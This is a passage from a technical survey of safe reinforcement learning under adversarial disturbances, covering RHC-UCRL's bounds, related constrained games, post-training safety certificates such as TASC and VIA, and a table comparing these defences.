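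2. Choose the agent's policy to do as well as possible against the worst adversary, assuming that the model errors are in the agent's favour. This optimism makes the agent explore.
3. Choose the adversary's policy to do as much harm as possible, assuming that the errors are against the agent. Then run both policies and collect more data.

The objective is the return minus a large fixed penalty $\lambda$ times any shortfall in the constraint. Unlike an ordinary Lagrangian, it gives no credit for slack. In the three-road car example with $\lambda = 100$, the policy that takes the fast route with probability 4/9 scores $6.89-100\times 0.05=1.89$ on the slippery road and 5.11 in the traffic jam. The adversary therefore picks the slippery road, where the car breaks its limit. A car that always takes the slow route incurs no penalty on any road, so its score is its worst-case reward of 6. With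 a large enough penalty, one adversary can look for violations first and for lost reward only when it finds none.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are smooth and easy enough to learn. They count only the episodes that violate the constraint, so safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. But they measure each violation against the adversary that the algorithm chose for that episode, which may not be the worst one. The algorithm must also control the adversary while it learns, which is possible in a simulator but not with real drivers.

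For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the bound on violation is proportional to

$$\beta_T^H\,C^H\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},$$

where $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, $\beta_T$ is the width of the model's error range, and $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics and policies respond to small changes. With $C = 2$ and episodes of 50 steps, $C^H$ alone is about $10^{15}$. The result describes what happens in the very long run and gives no useful limit for a realistic number of episodes.

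The experiments used two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright, while an adversary disturbed their motion. On the cart-pole task, RHC-UCRL kept its cost below the threshold of 30 and reached a reward close to 500 after about 4,000 episodes. It also stayed safe on the pendulum task. RHC-UCRL was compared only with RH-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm it extends, which broke the limit on both tasks, as could be expected of an algorithm that ignores cost. RHC-UCRL also earned slightly more reward than RH-UCRL on the cart-pole task, where the cost was the distance from the centre, so safety and reward hardly conflicted there. It earned less than RH-UCRL on the pendulum task.

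#### Earlier games with constraints

In 2023, Li and colleagues studied a constrained game in which an adversary acts on the dynamics, and used it to develop DRAC. Ganguly and colleagues' description of their own paper as, to their knowledge, "the first work to study safety-constrained RL under explicit adversarial dynamics" is therefore too broad.

The narrower claim, to have given the first bounds on regret and violation in such a setting, also has close precedents. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves that both grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ in a two-player game with a constraint. In that game, however, neither player's actions affect the other's state. The opponent can lower the agent's reward and use up a shared allowance, but it cannot move the agent into a dangerous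 state. The paper also lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in its measure of violation.

An appendix to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) comes closer. It defines regret and violation for a game in which an adversary tries both to drive the agent into an unsafe region and to lower its reward. However, its constraint must hold at every step, while RHC-UCRL limits an expected total. RHC-UCRL appears to be the first to combine such a limit with continuous states, unknown dynamics that both players influence, and a count of violations without cancellation.

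### Checking a policy after training

Instead of changing how an agent trains, a safety certificate states how large an attack a finished policy can withstand. Earlier certificates for attacked observations covered the agent's return or showed that its actions would not change. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argued that attacks are rare and that safety matters more than efficiency when one occurs. Their method, TASC, needs a trained policy, a known starting state, and a deterministic simulator. It tests a list of increasing perturbation budgets:

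1. At the starting state, calculate every action that an attack within the budget could cause.
2. Simulate each of these actions, and repeat the calculation at every state reached, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, certify this budget and try the next one. Otherwise, return the last budget that passed.

If the first step finds every possible action, no attack within the certified budget can cause a violation from that starting state before the last step. If it also includes no impossible actions, the certified budget differs from the true limit by at most one increment in the list of budgets.

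Checking every sequence of actions would be slow, since five possible actions at each of ten steps give almost 9.8 million sequences. But a small attack can usually cause only one or two different actions in each state. In three simulated driving tasks, TASC explored fewer than one in 10,000 nodes of the full tree when the limit was ten steps, and fewer than one in 100,000 when it was fifteen.

Each policy in these tests used one network to estimate the positions of other vehicles from an image and another to choose the action. Neither ordinary training nor simple adversarial training produced policies with useful certificates. A hybrid method that trained the whole policy against attacks, then separately trained the position estimates against them, gave the best balance between certified safety and reward without disturbance. The certificates still covered at most 15 decisions, and each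 starting state needs its own.

Later work on certification has mostly taken other approaches. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains controllers that can be verified as safe for a fixed number of steps in a learned model of the environment. This is weaker than proving that a controller keeps the system in a robust invariant set forever, but in practice it covered entire episodes.

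*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies a minimum expected return for policies that add random noise to their observations, as long as the attack's total size over the episode is limited. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a similar minimum for objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Making the agent more risk-averse first raised this minimum and then lowered it, because the policy became too cautious. Methods like these could in principle certify constraints as well, because an upper bound on cost is equivalent to a lower bound on negative cost.

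He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, train a wheeled robot with a limit on the average cost of its worst episodes. To check safety after training, they calculate every action the policy could take if its sensor readings were off by a bounded amount. Their score is the share of tested states where all of these actions keep a safe margin. The table compares their method, VIA, with two of the six others in the study.

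| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, which has no safety constraint | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, which limits expected cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest cost, but a larger share of VIA's states passed the verification check. He et al. conclude that average cost can miss risks that verification reveals. Verification can miss risks too, since TD3 came second on the verification score even though it collided in 15% of its runs.

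A likely reason is that the score treats each state separately. If 99% of states pass and a run visits 100 of them independently, only about 37% of runs contain only passing states. The check also covers only the action, while TASC follows each action to the next state and continues from there, so its certificate covers a sequence of errors.

### How the defences compare

No experiment has compared all of these defences, and they cannot be ranked from their published results. A violation rate under random noise is not comparable with a cost under a deliberate attack, and a shield's performance on a small grid is little guide to how it would perform on a walking robot. Even tasks with the same name can differ between studies. On Car-Circle without an attack, the standard agent earned a reward of 447 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and 175 in those for *TCRL*. Only comparisons within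 a single study are meaningful, such as the one between *TCRL* and older adversarial training.

The table therefore compares what each defence covers and requires. It includes adversarial training and DRAC for reference. The figures in the last column are relative to different baselines, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Defence | Disturbance covered | Type of constraint | Guarantee | Need for a model | Reward given up |
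|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Liu and colleagues | Altered observations | Expected total cost | None for the trained agent | None | 10% to 56% without an attack |
| DRAC, Li and colleagues | Bounded forces | Every step | Convergence of the exact version only | Exact version needs the dynamics | Earned more than two constrained methods without an adversary |
| *TCRL* | Altered observations, gradual or sudden | Expected total cost | Correct worst-case cost for a fixed policy, if calculated exactly | None | 7% to 17% without an attack |
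| Fuz-RL, Wan and colleagues | Random noise in sensors, actions or physics | Expected total cost | Equivalence theorem, which does not seem to cover the practical algorithm | None | Return rose in 31 of 36 disturbed tests |
| Robust shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Any transition model within the intervals | Probability of breaking a rule | Rule holds during and after training, with 95% confidence | Learns one from samples of every state and action | Large with few samples, small with many |
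| RHC-UCRL, Ganguly and colleagues | Adversary that acts on the dynamics | Expected total | Average violation shrinks to zero in the long run | Learns one during training | None on the cart-pole task, some on the pendulum |
| TASC, Wu and colleagues | Altered observations | Every step, up to 15 steps | No violation from a given start within the certified budget | Deterministic simulator | None from the check itself |
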